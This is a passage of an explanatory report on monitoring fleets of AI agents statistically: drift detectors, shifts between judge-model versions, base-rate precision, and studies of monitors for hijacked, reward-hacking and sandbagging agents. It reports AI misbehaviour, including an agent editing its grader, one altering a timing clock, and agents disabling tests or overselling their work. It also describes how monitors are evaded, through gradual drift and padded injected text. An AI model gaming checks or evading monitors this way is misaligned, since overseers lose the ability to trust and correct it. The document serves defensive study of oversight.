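The z-test's detection rates look good only because it raises alarms so readily. It raised one before the judge had changed in 16 of the 60 HelpSteer2 streams and 10 of the 60 TL;DR streams. Page-Hinkley raised few false alarms, but when a different model version made the judge slightly more lenient, it missed the change in 92% of HelpSteer2 cases and 60% of TL;DR cases. The change was real, but it moved most average scores by only 0.02 to 0.07 on a scale from 0 to 1.

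The e-process caught most of these cases, but slowly, with a median delay of 498 items on HelpSteer2 and 555 on TL;DR, or about 100 re-scored items. Its 3% false alarm rate is a rough estimate, based on two false alarms in 60 streams. The comparison also favours the e-process in one respect, because Li drew the re-scored items at random from a fixed set. The assumption behind the guarantee therefore held by design, which is not true of most agent metrics.

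Li's full system also has a main monitor for the product's quality, and Li calculated what it would cost. A judge call uses about 600 input tokens and 30 output tokens. This costs $0.00156 with the strong judge and $0.000195 with a cheap one, an eighth as much. The cheap judge scores every item, while the strong one scores only some. Relative to using the strong judge on everything, the cost is

cost fraction = 0.125 + (strong-judge calls / all items)

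In Li's main configuration, the strong judge scores 30% of the items and makes one further call for every five items to re-score the fixed set. The calculated cost is 0.125 + 0.30 + 0.20, or about 0.63, and the measured cost was about 0.64. A cheaper configuration cost 0.21 but missed most of the real declines in quality.

In a hard test where only one topic got worse, sampling 30% of items without the fixed set cost 0.43 and caught 72% of the declines, with a median delay of about 585 items. When the strong judge scored every item, it caught 98%, with a median delay of 327 items. The cost figures cover only model calls, not the people who rate the fixed items.

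### When the bets are not fair

Ville's inequality protects an operator only if the bets are fair for a well-behaved agent. Han and Qu (2026), in *When the Martingale Never Stops Firing*, tested a monitor of this kind on streams of forecasting errors from five real datasets, including electricity use and road traffic. The theory requires the scores to be exchangeable, meaning that their order carries no information. If they are, a 5% limit would allow false alarms in about seven of the 135 runs, but all 135 raised one. On artificial streams that were exchangeable, the same software raised an alarm in at most one of 60 runs.

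Some of the real streams may have contained genuine changes, since Han and Qu didn't claim they were stable. But when the monitor's scores came from a model that adapted during the run, it also raised alarms in all 60 runs on artificial data without drift. E-detectors did no better on the real streams, even with alarm limits up to 100,000. Han and Qu recommend reporting how often a monitor raises alarms on clean data, alongside any theoretical guarantee. Agent metrics with weekly cycles, or with busy periods that last several days, could break the assumption in the same way.

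Updating the baseline as the agent changes can remove some of these alarms. When Helm and colleagues replaced their fixed limits with limits based on the latest 200 steps, the false alarms from ordinary learning mostly disappeared. But a gradual attack could evade the moving limits. An agent that turned hostile over 10 steps set off repeated alarms, while one that took 800 steps stayed largely within the limits and did lasting damage to the other agents' accuracy. Helm and colleagues conjecture that every monitor faces this trade-off.

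### How little a short record can show

Controlling false alarms over repeated checks can leave a monitor barely able to detect anything. In *The Silent Cost of Conversation History in LLM Reasoning*, Şenol (2026) looked for early warnings that a model was losing track of a long conversation. In 100-turn dialogues about budgets, inventories and similar records, three models' accuracy fell from about 60% in the first five turns to about 10% after turn 20. Şenol tested five standard detectors, including CUSUM and Page-Hinkley, on measures of the models' reply quality.

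In a replay of shorter maths conversations, with the detectors calibrated to a family-wise error rate of 5%, the best configuration caught only 6.7% of the changes. In the 100-turn dialogues, measures other than accuracy revealed at most 11% of the scheduled changes in difficulty within 33 turns.

The measures themselves were part of the problem. As one model's accuracy collapsed, the similarity score for its repeated answers rose from 0.94 to 0.98. A model that has adopted a wrong total can keep reasoning from it consistently. The decline also began on the first turn, even in the dialogues meant to define normal behaviour, so the detectors had no healthy baseline.

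The rest of the problem was too little data. Şenol calculated the smallest drop in accuracy that a simple threshold could detect 80% of the time, starting from 80% accuracy and averaging over 20 turns:

| Dialogues pooled | One look at a 5% false-positive rate | 5% divided over 67 looks |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 24 points | 38 points |
| 6 | 10 points | 15 points |
| 18 | 5 points | 9 points |

The detectors did worse than this in simulations. With a single dialogue, they detected a drop within 33 turns 80% of the time only when accuracy fell by about 50 points, whereas the real changes in difficulty lowered it by 10 to 30 points. Pooling six dialogues reduced the detectable drop to 20 points, and pooling 18 reduced it to 10. The models were small or old by current standards, but the arithmetic applies to any model.

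Pooling helps when many agents change together, such as after a bad software update. It helps much less with finding one misbehaving agent, because the normal agents dilute the signal. Li found the same effect when quality fell slightly in a single topic. A monitor that pooled all the topics never detected the drop, while one that tracked each topic separately detected it in 72% of cases with the same amount of sampling.

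### When the judge changes instead of the agents

Some metrics in a behavioural profile depend on another model, such as a judge that rates the quality of an agent's answers or identifies refusals. If the provider updates that model, every agent's scores on those metrics can shift on the same day, although no agent has changed.

*LLM Judges as Raters* (Sunkavalli, 2026) measured the effect by having 12 models grade the same student essays. The models included five pairs of older and newer versions, and in every pair the newer version graded significantly more harshly or more leniently than the older one. The largest change lowered the average score by 133 points out of 1,000, or 0.74 standard deviations of the human scores.

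Averaging makes such a shift stand out even more. Suppose an agent's daily quality score is the mean score of 100 independent answers, and that those scores vary as much as the essays' did. The mean's standard deviation is a tenth of a single score's, so a shift of 0.74 standard deviations becomes one of 7.4. With an alert limit of 3 standard deviations, virtually all 10,000 agents would trigger an alert on the same day.

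A new version of a judge can be more lenient or stricter than the old one, so an operator can't correct for the change by assuming that newer judges are harsher. *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift* (Zhang and Yang, 2026) compared old and new versions of three open models as judges of research proposals. The new Qwen was more lenient than the old one by about 0.3 standard deviations, while the new Gemma showed weak signs of being stricter. The new Mistral gave 93% of the proposals the same score, and switching to it changed 59% of the proposals selected as the top 30%. Adding a constant to the scores can't fix a judge that no longer distinguishes good work from bad, and a profile built on such scores might be useless even if it raises few alerts.

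The usual check is to re-score a fixed set of items whenever the judge might have changed. Sunkavalli found that 20 essays were enough to detect four of the five version changes at least 86% of the time, but detecting the smallest, a shift of 19 points, took about 100 essays. Zhang and Yang propose an audit of about 200 calls that also tests for changes in the ranking and for bunched scores. The operator uses the result to decide whether to adjust the scores, re-score the old items or stop using the new judge.

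Li's fixed set does this continuously. Changes in the product can't affect those items or their human ratings, so a change in the gap between the judge's ratings and the human ones indicates that the judge has changed. If the fixed set raises an alarm before the main monitor does, or within a set number of items afterwards, the system attributes the problem to the judge. With the stricter prompt and a window of 300 items, it did so correctly in 110 of 120 HelpSteer2 streams and all 120 TL;DR streams. In half of these streams the product had also become worse. The system is designed to attribute the problem to the judge in such cases, so the operator has to check the product again after fixing the judge.

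The fixed set also has to produce evidence faster than the main monitor. When Li used only 50 fixed items and re-scored one after every 20 items, the system wrongly attributed the change to the product in 98 of 120 HelpSteer2 streams with a large artificial change in the judge. The human ratings can also go out of date if people's idea of a good answer changes. The gap will then no longer show whether the judge has changed, and somebody will have to rate the items again.

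## How likely is it that a flagged agent is misbehaving?

At a limit of 3, the operator of the invented fleet has about 534 flagged agents to review on an average day. Ten of the 10,000 agents are misbehaving, and the monitor catches 8.5 of them on average. It also flags 5.3% of the other 9,990, because each of them has 20 chances a day to cross a limit by accident:

| | Alert | No alert | Total |
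|---|---|---|---|
| **Misbehaving** | 8.5 | 1.5 | 10 |
| **Well-behaved** | 526 | 9,464 | 9,990 |
| **All agents** | 534 | 9,466 | 10,000 |

The precision is 8.5/534, or 1.6%. A reviewer who opens one of these alerts at random has about a 1 in 63 chance of finding a misbehaving agent, even though the monitor catches 85% of misbehaving agents and raises no alert on 95% of well-behaved ones. People can easily mistake the chance that a misbehaving agent raises an alert (85%) for the chance that an alert is on a misbehaving agent (1.6%). This mistake ignores the prevalence of misbehaviour and is called the base-rate fallacy.

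### Bayes' theorem

The table is an application of Bayes' theorem, which gives the probability of a cause once its effect has appeared. In the terms used here:

precision = (prevalence × detection rate) / (prevalence × detection rate + (1 − prevalence) × false-positive rate)

The numerator is the share of all agents that are both misbehaving and flagged. The denominator adds the share that are well-behaved but flagged, so it covers all flagged agents. For the fleet, this gives (0.001 × 0.85) / (0.001 × 0.85 + 0.999 × 0.053), or 1.6% again.

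The theorem is easier to use in the form of odds:

odds after an alert = odds before it × (detection rate / false-positive rate)

Before an alert, the odds that an agent is misbehaving are 1 to 999. An alert multiplies these odds by 0.85/0.053, or about 16, which makes them 16 to 999. The probability of misbehaviour therefore rises from 0.1% to about 1.6%, which is still low because so few agents misbehave.

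Catching more misbehaviour hardly improves precision. If the monitor caught all ten misbehaving agents, precision would rise only from 1.6% to 1.9%. Halving the false-positive rate instead would nearly double precision, from 1.6% to 3.1%.

The 1.6% is an average over alerts that differ greatly in how strongly they suggest misbehaviour. Suppose the operator knows that misbehaviour raises exactly one of the 20 metrics by 4 standard deviations, but not which one. If one metric has a score of z and the others are close to their means, the odds of misbehaviour are multiplied by about e^(4z − 8)/20. At z = 3, the agent has only a 0.3% chance of being one of the ten misbehaving agents. At z = 4 the chance is 13%, and at z = 5 it is 89%. Reviewers should therefore start with the largest departures if the metrics follow a bell curve. With the log-normal metrics described earlier, about 440 scores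 a day would exceed z = 5 by chance, so a score that high would be weak evidence.

Waiting for repeated alerts also raises precision. If alerts are independent from day to day, about 28 well-behaved agents and seven misbehaving ones raise alerts on two given days in a row, so precision is 21%. With three days in a row, precision is 81%. A real fleet would gain less from waiting, because well-behaved agents with quiet baselines also raise repeated alerts.

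### How low the false-positive rate must be

The formula also works backwards. For half of all alerts to be true, the number of flagged well-behaved agents can't exceed the number of flagged misbehaving ones. With a prevalence of 0.1% and a detection rate of 80%, the highest acceptable false-positive rate is

(0.001 × 0.8) / 0.999 = 0.08% of well-behaved agents per day

That is eight false alarms a day in the whole fleet. With 20 independent metrics, this allows each test a false-positive rate of about 0.004%, or one in 25,000. For 90% of alerts to be true, the operator would have to keep false alarms below one a day. The invented fleet can't meet even the first target, because a limit high enough for a 0.004% false-positive rate would catch fewer than half of the misbehaving agents each day.

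Even a detector that raised no false alarms in a test would need about 3,700 independent well-behaved cases to show with 95% confidence that its false-positive rate is below 0.08%. A running fleet produces that many cases in a day. When misbehaviour is rare, nearly all flagged agents are well-behaved, so the share of agents flagged is a good estimate of the false-positive rate. The detection rate is much harder to learn from ordinary operation, because nobody knows how many misbehaving agents the detector missed.

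### Axelsson's argument about intrusion detection

Computer security has faced the same problem. *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (Axelsson, 2000) applies Bayes' theorem to systems that monitor computers for break-ins. It begins with a medical test that is 99% accurate for both sick and healthy people. If one person in 10,000 has the disease, someone who tests positive has only about a 1% chance of being ill.

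The main example is a small computer installation with a couple of dozen users. Each day it writes a million log records and has two intrusions, each affecting ten records, so one record in 50,000 belongs to an intrusion. If the detector catches every intrusion and has a false-positive rate of one in 100,000, about 66% of its alarms are true. With a more realistic detection rate of 70%, 58% are true. Grouping the records in tens gives 100,000 events a day. A false-positive rate of one in 1,000 would then produce about 100 false alarms a day, and only 2% of alarms would be true.

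Axelsson concluded that the main limit on an intrusion detection system is how well it suppresses false alarms, not how well it recognises attacks. An operator should compare the number of false alarms with the number of actual intrusions, because comparing it with the number of harmless events makes almost any detector look good.

The paper then compared this requirement with published test results. The detectors that looked for unusual behaviour, as behavioural profiles do, had false-positive rates at least ten times too high. Some detectors that looked for known signs of particular attacks came close to meeting the requirement, though it was unclear whether they would do as well outside the tests.

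Axelsson also raised an objection to applying the example to behavioural profiles. An intruder who uses a stolen identity may affect far more than ten records, and a detector that watches the account over time has more evidence. The same is true of an AI agent that misbehaves for weeks. Misbehaviour can be much more prevalent among agents than among single records, which is one advantage of profiling. But even at the invented fleet's prevalence of one in 1,000, false alarms outnumber true ones by 62 to 1.

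### Test sets with too many attacks

Researchers often test agent monitors on data in which misbehaviour is common. Abbasi, Núñez and Shahraki (2026), in *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents*, examined eleven evaluations of detectors that look for compromised or abnormal agents in records of their actions. In the test sets that mixed normal and abnormal cases, attacks or anomalies made up 16% to 86% of the samples. None of the eleven varied that share to measure how the detectors would perform when attacks were rare.

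The researchers then built several detectors and tested them on AgentDrift, a benchmark of synthetic agent sessions. In the attacked sessions, the agent follows instructions that somebody planted in a tool's output. One detector was a logistic regression, a simple statistical model that adds up weighted features. It used the number of calls to each tool and ten general features, such as session length and the share of calls that appeared to change something, so it is fairly close to a behavioural profile.

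The detector's AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) was 0.879. AUROC is the probability that a detector scores a randomly chosen attacked session higher than a randomly chosen session without a successful attack. Guessing gives 0.5, and a perfect detector gets 1. Since the measure compares one session of each kind, it doesn't depend on how common attacks are.

Abbasi and colleagues set the alarm threshold to catch 80% of the attacks in the training data. On the test data, the detector caught 77% of attacked sessions and flagged 19% of the others. Applying Bayes' theorem to those two rates gives:

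| Share of sessions attacked | Precision |
|---|---|
| 50%, as in the test set | 80% |
| 10% | 31% |
| 2% | 7.6% |
| 1% | 3.9% |
| 0.1% | 0.4% |

At a 2% attack rate, the first detector raised 12.2 false alerts for every true one, and a security team would have to review about a fifth of all sessions. A second detector, a small neural network that read the sequence of tool calls, flagged only 4.5% of the harmless sessions. At the same attack rate, 24% of the sessions it flagged were attacks, although its AUROC of 0.936 was only modestly better than the first detector's.

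In the same way, the precision of *StepShield*'s LLMJudge would fall from 60% to 1.7% at the invented fleet's prevalence of 0.1%.

Precision also depends on which harmless sessions a test contains. AgentDrift includes "hard negatives", harmless sessions that are hard to tell from attacks. The logistic regression flagged 12% of the ordinary harmless sessions but 39% of the hard negatives. With an attack rate of 2%, its precision would be 11.7% if all harmless sessions were ordinary and 3.9% if all were hard negatives. The 7.6% comes from a test set with 27% hard negatives. An operator whose agents often do legitimate work that looks suspicious should expect precision towards the lower end of this range.

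The detection and false-positive rates can also change after deployment. When Abbasi and colleagues hid all the tool names, as if every tool were new to the detector, the false-positive rate rose from 19% to 66% for the logistic regression and from 4.5% to 74% for the neural network. Adding 1,200 characters to an attacker's planted text cut the logistic regression's detection rate from 77% to 3%, though the researchers didn't check whether the longer attacks would still have fooled the agents.

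The next test used recorded runs of real models on AgentDojo, another benchmark. The first two columns below show the AUROC of detectors trained on AgentDrift, and the third is for the same kinds of detector trained on other AgentDojo tasks. AlignmentCheck is a published monitor that needed no training on either benchmark. It uses a language model to judge, from the user's request and the agent's actions, whether the latest action serves a goal the user didn't set.

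| Detector | On AgentDrift | Moved to AgentDojo | Trained on AgentDojo |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 0.879 | 0.473 | 0.797 |
| Neural network | 0.936 | 0.513 | 0.840 |
| Classifier using the full text | 0.999 | 0.520 | 0.996 |
| AlignmentCheck, using Llama 3.3 | 0.856 | 0.930 | – |

None of the trained detectors did better than chance on the new benchmark. The text classifier's near-perfect score came largely from quirks in how each dataset was made. In AgentDrift's training data, the token "2026" appeared in 74% of the harmless sessions but in under 5% of the attacked ones. In AgentDojo, five fixed attack phrases were enough to separate almost all the attacked runs from the harmless ones.

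AlignmentCheck did transfer, probably because it judges whether an action serves the user instead of relying on patterns in one dataset. But its built-in decision rule flagged 17% of AgentDojo's harmless runs, so its precision would be 9.6% if 2% of runs were attacks. With Claude Sonnet 5.5 instead of Llama, it flagged only 3.8% of them, and its estimated precision rose to 32%. On AgentDrift, however, the Claude version flagged 31% of the sessions without an attack, so its precision there would be 5.4%.

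These results are strong evidence that a high score on one benchmark doesn't predict how many alerts will be true in use. They are weaker evidence about any particular product, because Abbasi and colleagues mostly tested detectors they had built themselves, AgentDrift is synthetic, and the AgentDojo comparison included only 392 harmless runs.

### AI models as auditors

Hall and Thompson (2026), in *How reliably can AI audit AI?*, tested whether language models could find misbehaviour by reading the full record of an agent's work. This is closer to per-output checking than to profiling, but the same arithmetic applies. They looked for reward hacking, which is cheating on a task to get a high score, and sandbagging, which is deliberately performing below one's ability. In one case of reward hacking, OpenAI's o3 model edited the function that graded its programming work so that the work would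 always pass.

The test data came from MALT, a collection of 10,919 agent runs released by METR (2025), an organisation that evaluates AI models. Human reviewers checked all the runs labelled as misbehaviour and 1,014 of the harmless ones. At a false-positive rate of 5%, METR's best monitors caught 87% of the reward hacking and 78% of the sandbagging. Hall and Thompson repeated the test with newer models, including GPT-6 Astra and Opus 4.8. At the same false-positive rate, their strongest auditors caught nearly all the reward hacking and about 80% of the sandbagging.

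Here is the precision of such auditors at lower prevalences, with "nearly all" rounded up to 100%:

| Prevalence | Catching every case | Catching 80% of cases |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 17% | 14% |
| 0.1% | 2.0% | 1.6% |

If 0.1% of runs involve misbehaviour, an auditor that catches every case but also flags 5% of harmless runs will be wrong in about 49 of 50 alerts. METR estimated that it could handle a false-positive rate of about 5% in its own evaluations, given their scale and the researchers' time. A company with far more runs may not have enough reviewers.

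The detection rates may also be overestimates. Most of the sandbagging in MALT came from models that researchers had instructed to underperform, and these attempts were often obvious. The monitors could also miss blatant cheating. In one run, an agent that had to speed up a program altered the clock used to time it, which made the program seem 1,000 times faster. The monitor, o4-mini, gave the run a suspicion score of 0 out of 10.

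Hall and Thompson conclude that these auditors can't feasibly catch almost every case of misbehaviour, because a threshold low enough to do so produces too many false alarms. They consider the auditors extremely useful for estimating how common misbehaviour is. This doesn't require knowing which alerts are true, and if the false alarm rate is known, the expected number of false alarms can be subtracted from the total.

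### Subtracting the false alarms

The share of runs that an auditor flags is the sum of true and false alerts:

flagged share = prevalence × detection rate + (1 − prevalence) × false-positive rate

Solving for the prevalence gives

prevalence = (flagged share − false-positive rate) / (detection rate − false-positive rate)

Suppose an auditor with a detection rate of 80% and a false-positive rate of 5% flags 575 of 10,000 runs, or 5.75%. The estimated prevalence of misbehaviour is (5.75 − 5)/(80 − 5), or 1%. The operator still doesn't know which 80 of the 575 alerts are true, but has a reasonable estimate of how many runs were bad. With 10,000 runs, the 95% interval from random variation is about 0.4% to 1.6%.

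This works much less well for rare misbehaviour. At a prevalence of 0.1%, the auditor would flag 5.075% of runs, compared with 5% if there were no misbehaviour. Telling those two apart takes hundreds of thousands of runs and an extremely accurate value for the false-positive rate. If the auditor assumed a false-positive rate of 5% but the true rate were 5.1%, the estimated prevalence would be too high by 0.13 percentage points, which is more than the prevalence itself, and collecting more runs wouldn't remove that error.

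MALT's 1,014 reviewed harmless runs are too few for such accuracy. A false-positive rate of 5% measured on that many runs has a 95% margin of error of about 1.3 percentage points, which leads to a margin of 1.8 points in the estimated prevalence. MALT has another 8,229 runs that METR presumed harmless, but METR expects about 6% of those labels to be wrong. So Hall and Thompson's conclusion is convincing for behaviour that occurs in perhaps 5% or 10% of runs, but doubtful for behaviour in one run in 1,000.

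An operator can estimate the number of bad runs without knowing the false-positive rate by reviewing a random sample of the alerts. If people check 100 of the 575 alerts and find that 14 are true, there are about 80 true alerts overall. Dividing by the detection rate of 80% gives 100 bad runs, or 1% of the 10,000. This estimate still depends on knowing the detection rate, and it could easily be off by half because the sample is small.

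A change in prevalence is also easier to measure than prevalence itself. If the flagged share rises from 5.75% to 7.25% while the auditor's error rates stay the same, prevalence has risen by about two percentage points, and an error in the assumed false-positive rate barely affects that estimate. The comparison fails if the agents' work changes in a way that makes harmless runs look more suspicious.

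### How common is misbehaviour?

The invented fleet's prevalence of 0.1% is an assumption. Transluce's *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* (2026) provides measurements from about 8,600 sessions in which people used coding agents for real work. Some sessions came from Transluce's own staff, and the rest came from *SWE-chat*, a public dataset of sessions by open-source developers.

A language model judged each session for two behaviours. "Monitor evasion" means weakening or skipping a check on the agent's work without the user's permission, such as turning off a failing test. "Overselling" means giving the user a better impression of the work than the evidence supports. The judge marked a case as severe if it had serious consequences or the agent's conduct was flagrant.

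The table shows how often the judge found each behaviour. In brackets is the precision that a hypothetical detector would have at that prevalence, with a detection rate of 80% and a false-positive rate of 5%:

| Behaviour | *SWE-chat* sessions | Transluce's own sessions |
|---|---|---|
| Any overselling | 34.7% (89%) | 5.7% (49%) |
| Any monitor evasion | 14.7% (73%) | 0.7% (10%) |
| Severe monitor evasion | 1.9% (24%) | 0.0% (about 0%) |
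| Severe overselling | 1.8% (23%) | 0.1% (1.6%) |

The same detector could therefore be right in nine alerts out of ten or in fewer than one in 50, depending on whose sessions it is run on and what the operator counts as misbehaviour. Prevalence in one organisation is a poor guide to prevalence in another. Monitor evasion was about 20 times as common in the *SWE-chat* sessions as in Transluce's own. Even within *SWE-chat*, one user accounted for 41 of the severe cases, or almost half. Without those cases, the severe rate would fall to about 1.1%.

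A stricter definition of misbehaviour lowers the prevalence and also creates hard negatives (harmless cases that resemble misbehaviour), like those in AgentDrift. If only severe evasion counts, the 12.8% of *SWE-chat* sessions with milder evasion are classed as harmless, and a detector will probably flag many of them. If it flags them as often as the severe ones, its precision falls to about 9%, rather than the 24% expected from lower prevalence alone.

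The judge's mistakes also affect the measured rates, since false alarms raise them and missed cases lower them. Transluce found it difficult to catch agents that misled by leaving something out, and labelled a case severe only when the transcript alone seemed to prove it. The judge found monitor evasion in only 0.7% of Transluce's own sessions, so its false-positive rate for that behaviour can't have been much above 0.7% there. It could be higher in the *SWE-chat* sessions, which may contain more ambiguous cases.

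### Per action, per session or per agent

Prevalence also depends on whether it is measured per tool call, per session or per day. *SWE-chat* contains about 355,000 tool calls in 6,000 sessions, or 59 per session. If 1.9% of sessions involve severe monitor evasion, and each of those contains a single bad tool call, then about one tool call in 3,100 is bad. At the same rate per session, an agent that handled ten sessions a day would have a 17% chance of at least one severe case a day, if the cases were independent.

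One user had almost half the cases, so the cases probably aren't independent. Profiling works better when misbehaviour is clustered in a few agents, because a smaller share of agents is affected and each one leaves more evidence. If misbehaviour is scattered across the fleet, many agents will take a bad action at some point, but few will have an unusual profile.

The rate of monitor evasion also depends on which sessions are counted. Many coding sessions have no test or review for an agent to evade, so, as Transluce notes, they can't contain monitor evasion. Counting only sessions with some form of check would give a higher rate, which would be more useful to an operator who requires a check in every session.

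### Incident counts without a denominator

Published lists of incidents don't show how common misbehaviour is, because they count the bad cases but not all the cases in which something could have gone wrong. If reported incidents double while the number of agent sessions quadruples, the number of reported incidents per session has halved. The count can also rise because more people are looking for incidents.

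Even a dataset with both numbers can be misleading. MALT contains 103 unprompted cases of reward hacking among its 10,919 runs, or about 1%, but METR warns that the frequency of labels in the dataset isn't a meaningful base rate. METR found these cases by looking for suspicious scores and keywords, and it added many runs in which it had told models to misbehave.

OpenAI reported monitoring tens of millions of its internal coding agents' trajectories over five months, according to the trade publication SecurityBrief. About 1,000 conversations raised alerts of moderate severity, and no real conversation reached the highest level, meant for behaviour such as coherent scheming. That is fewer than one moderate alert per 10,000 trajectories, far below the rate of severe cases in *SWE-chat*.

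But the two figures measure different things. OpenAI's figure counts alerts, many of which came from employees deliberately testing the system, and it leaves out anything the monitor missed. The monitor flagged every incident that employees had reported separately, which suggests a high detection rate for misbehaviour that people notice. This is not evidence about misbehaviour that both the employees and the monitor missed.

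## Why are real changes in an agent's behaviour often harmless?

A behavioural alert is evidence that an agent differs from its baseline. It is evidence of misbehaviour only to the extent that misbehaving agents differ from their baselines more often than well-behaved ones do, and well-behaved agents change frequently. For example, an agent that exports 10,000 customer records for an annual audit can have the same metrics as one that exports them for a thief, so a test can correctly detect a change in both without showing which one is misbehaving.

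So far, every false alarm in the invented fleet has come from chance. Suppose now that on any given day 1% of the well-behaved agents are doing something new, which harmlessly moves one metric by 10 standard deviations:

| Limit on z | Misbehaving agents flagged | Flagged by chance | Flagged after a harmless change | Precision | Precision without harmless changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 8.5 | 521 | 100 | 1.4% | 1.6% |
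| 4 | 5.0 | 13 | 100 | 4.3% | 28% |
| 5 | 1.6 | 0.1 | 100 | 1.6% | 93% |

Raising the limit from 4 to 5 now lowers precision, because the higher limit misses most of the misbehaving agents and still flags all 100 harmless changes.

Collecting more data doesn't solve this problem. Suppose an agent's refusal rate rises from 3% to 3.5% because its users have started asking slightly different questions. Over one day of 1,000 outputs, the rise is less than one standard deviation. Over 30 days it is about five, because the standard deviation of a rate shrinks with the square root of the number of outputs. The evidence of a change is now very strong, but the change is just as harmless. Ignoring differences below, say, two percentage points would prevent this alarm but also hide some serious problems, since five leaked records in 1,000 outputs amount to only half a percentage point.

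### Sommer and Paxson's objection

The classic version of this objection comes from network security. In *Outside the Closed World* (2010), Robin Sommer and Vern Paxson asked why so few network operators used anomaly detectors, despite years of research on detecting break-ins from unusual traffic. They argued that machine learning works best when it has examples of every category it must recognise. A spam filter is trained on both spam and ordinary mail, whereas an anomaly detector is usually trained only on normal traffic and flags anything unfamiliar as suspicious. This approach works only in a "closed world", where the training data cover every kind of normal behaviour.

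Sommer and Paxson also described a "semantic gap" between detecting unusual traffic and telling an operator whether it is an attack. That depends partly on local policy, since one organisation may forbid file sharing that another considers routine. They recommended detectors with a narrow purpose, whose alerts an operator can interpret.

The objection applies to AI agents at least as strongly, because companies use agents for open-ended work and keep changing what they work with.

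### New tasks, users and tools

*Sequential statistical inference for Large Language Models* (2026) lists several reasons why a deployed system's behaviour may shift. Users ask for different things, new kinds of users arrive, and the documents or tools available to the system change. The list also includes attackers, but a metric rarely shows which cause is responsible. Ramil and colleagues give the example of an agent whose documented response time is under 200 milliseconds but whose measured response time is 220. The difference might come from a change in the model, competition for computing resources or malicious modification.

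Sometimes an agent has to change to remain useful. In a simulation by Helm and colleagues, five agents answered 50 questions, and the correct answers to ten of these changed over time. Agents that never replaced a stored answer soon settled into stable behaviour, but their accuracy on the changing questions fell to about 20%, no better than chance. Agents that kept updating their memories stayed much more accurate on those questions, and their behaviour kept changing. A monitor with a fixed baseline would therefore have flagged the more accurate agents more often.

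New tools can cause false alarms even when agents use them properly. Abbasi and colleagues hid tool names and showed that unfamiliar tools can cause a detector to flag most harmless sessions. This happened in their neural network mainly because its training data contained no unknown tools, so its score for one was arbitrary. When the researchers randomly hid a fifth of the tool names during training, the false-positive rate stayed between 5% and 7%, even with every name hidden in the test. This training fixes a fault in the detector, but it can't show whether the agent should be using the new tool.

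### A model update that shifts the whole fleet

A new task usually affects one agent or a few, but a model update can affect every agent at once. Suppose an update raises one metric by 1 standard deviation throughout the invented fleet. Before the update, 27 agents (0.27%) are beyond the limits, which are 3 standard deviations either side of the mean. Afterwards, the upper limit is only 2 standard deviations above the new mean and the lower limit is 4 below it, so about 230 agents (2.3%) are beyond the limits.

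The number of well-behaved agents with an alert on at least one of the 20 metrics rises from 526 to about 720 a day and stays there until the operator changes the baseline. If the update raised every metric by 1 standard deviation, about 37% of the fleet would be flagged each day.

An update can also hide misbehaviour. If it lowers a metric by 1 standard deviation and misbehaviour raises the same metric by 4, the net shift is 3. The metric's chance of crossing the limit on a given day then falls from 84% to 50%.

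The operator may not know that an update has happened. *Test Before You Deploy* (2026) points out that the provider of a hosted model can change its weights, safety policies or supporting infrastructure without changing the address that agents send requests to. Such changes are still easy to notice in a large fleet, because the average z-score of 10,000 independent agents has a standard error of only 0.01. Even a shift of 0.05 standard deviations would stand out, although it would hardly affect the number of individual alerts. An update to a judge model can shift the average in the same way.

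### Harmless work that looks like misbehaviour

*Detecting Shadow AI* (Canale and Soulis, 2026) tested behavioural rules on the related problem of finding AI agents that employees run on company computers without approval. One rule flagged any interpreter (a program that runs scripts) that had an encrypted connection to a remote service and had started a command shell. A broader rule applied the same test to every program.

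Canale and Soulis call two programs "behavioural twins" if they behave identically but differ in identity, such as the service they connect to. A detector that uses only behaviour must classify both the same way. If one is an AI agent and the other is not, the detector will either miss the agent or raise a false alarm.

Canale and Soulis ran 12 synthetic agents and nine benign workloads five times each on one Windows workstation. Both rules flagged four of the nine benign workloads. Three were twins, which the researchers had built by pointing the agents' own scripts at ordinary services, such as a software package index. The fourth, a routine installation of a software package, was the only one flagged among the six workloads that weren't built as twins. The result depends on how many twins the researchers included, so four out of nine is not an estimate of the false-positive rate in a real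 company. The study does show that adjusting a threshold can't remove these false alarms, though richer behavioural data, such as the timing of a model's replies, might separate some real agents from ordinary software.

The difficulty also affects monitors that read the full record of an agent's work. Kezendirane (2026), in *Hacking or Just Failing?*, had agents check orders against delivery records. Each agent saw a score equal to the share of orders in its report that it had marked complete. It could cheat by removing unfinished orders from the report or marking orders complete without doing the work. But an agent that mistakenly recorded several wrong quantities and then marked those orders complete could get the same inflated score.

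The main test used 60 runs of a small model, Llama 3.1 8B. They included 14 attempts to cheat, 35 honest failures and nine honest successes; Kezendirane excluded the other two. The table shows what the monitors flagged when they had the full record and a list of the changes each action made:

| Monitor | Cheating attempts | Honest failures | Honest successes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 8B, prompt naming two forbidden actions | 13 of 14 | 20 of 35 | 4 of 9 |
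| Llama 8B, prompt defining cheating by its effect | 4 of 14 | 0 of 35 | 0 of 8 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, same effect-based prompt | 9 of 14 | 1 of 35 | 0 of 9 |
| Two fixed rules | 14 of 14 | 1 of 35 | 0 of 9 |

With the first prompt, only 13 of the small monitor's 37 alerts were true. Changing the prompt removed the false alarms but also most of the detections. The more capable Gemini model did better, but its advantage is uncertain because there were only 14 cheating attempts. Its AUROC for distinguishing cheating attempts from honest failures with inflated scores was 0.80, with a 95% interval from 0.66 to 0.93.

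A larger set of runs suggests that the small monitor was flagging ordinary work in general, not only mistaking failure for cheating. With the first prompt, it flagged 48% of 162 honest failures and 35% of 113 honest successes. In nearly all of these failures, the agent's score was lower than its real progress, so an inflated score can't explain the alarms.

### What the remedies can hide

Comparing each agent with its peer group removes the extra alerts caused by an update that shifts the whole group equally. But an agent can also differ from its peers because its assignment is unusual. *ProvAgent* (2026), a system that uses AI models to investigate security alerts, instructs its analyst model not to treat a mismatch with a benign peer as proof of an anomaly unless the unusual behaviour itself looks suspicious.

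Comparing agents with their peers can also miss problems that the whole group shares. If an attacker compromises a tool that every support agent uses, each agent may still look normal beside the others. *Security Considerations for Multi-agent Systems* (2026) describes a related weakness when separate teams monitor separate groups. Each team can find its own agents within their baselines while a harmful pattern spans the groups. For example, customer-support and account-management agents might keep passing the same case back and forth, and each transfer would look routine to the team that saw it.

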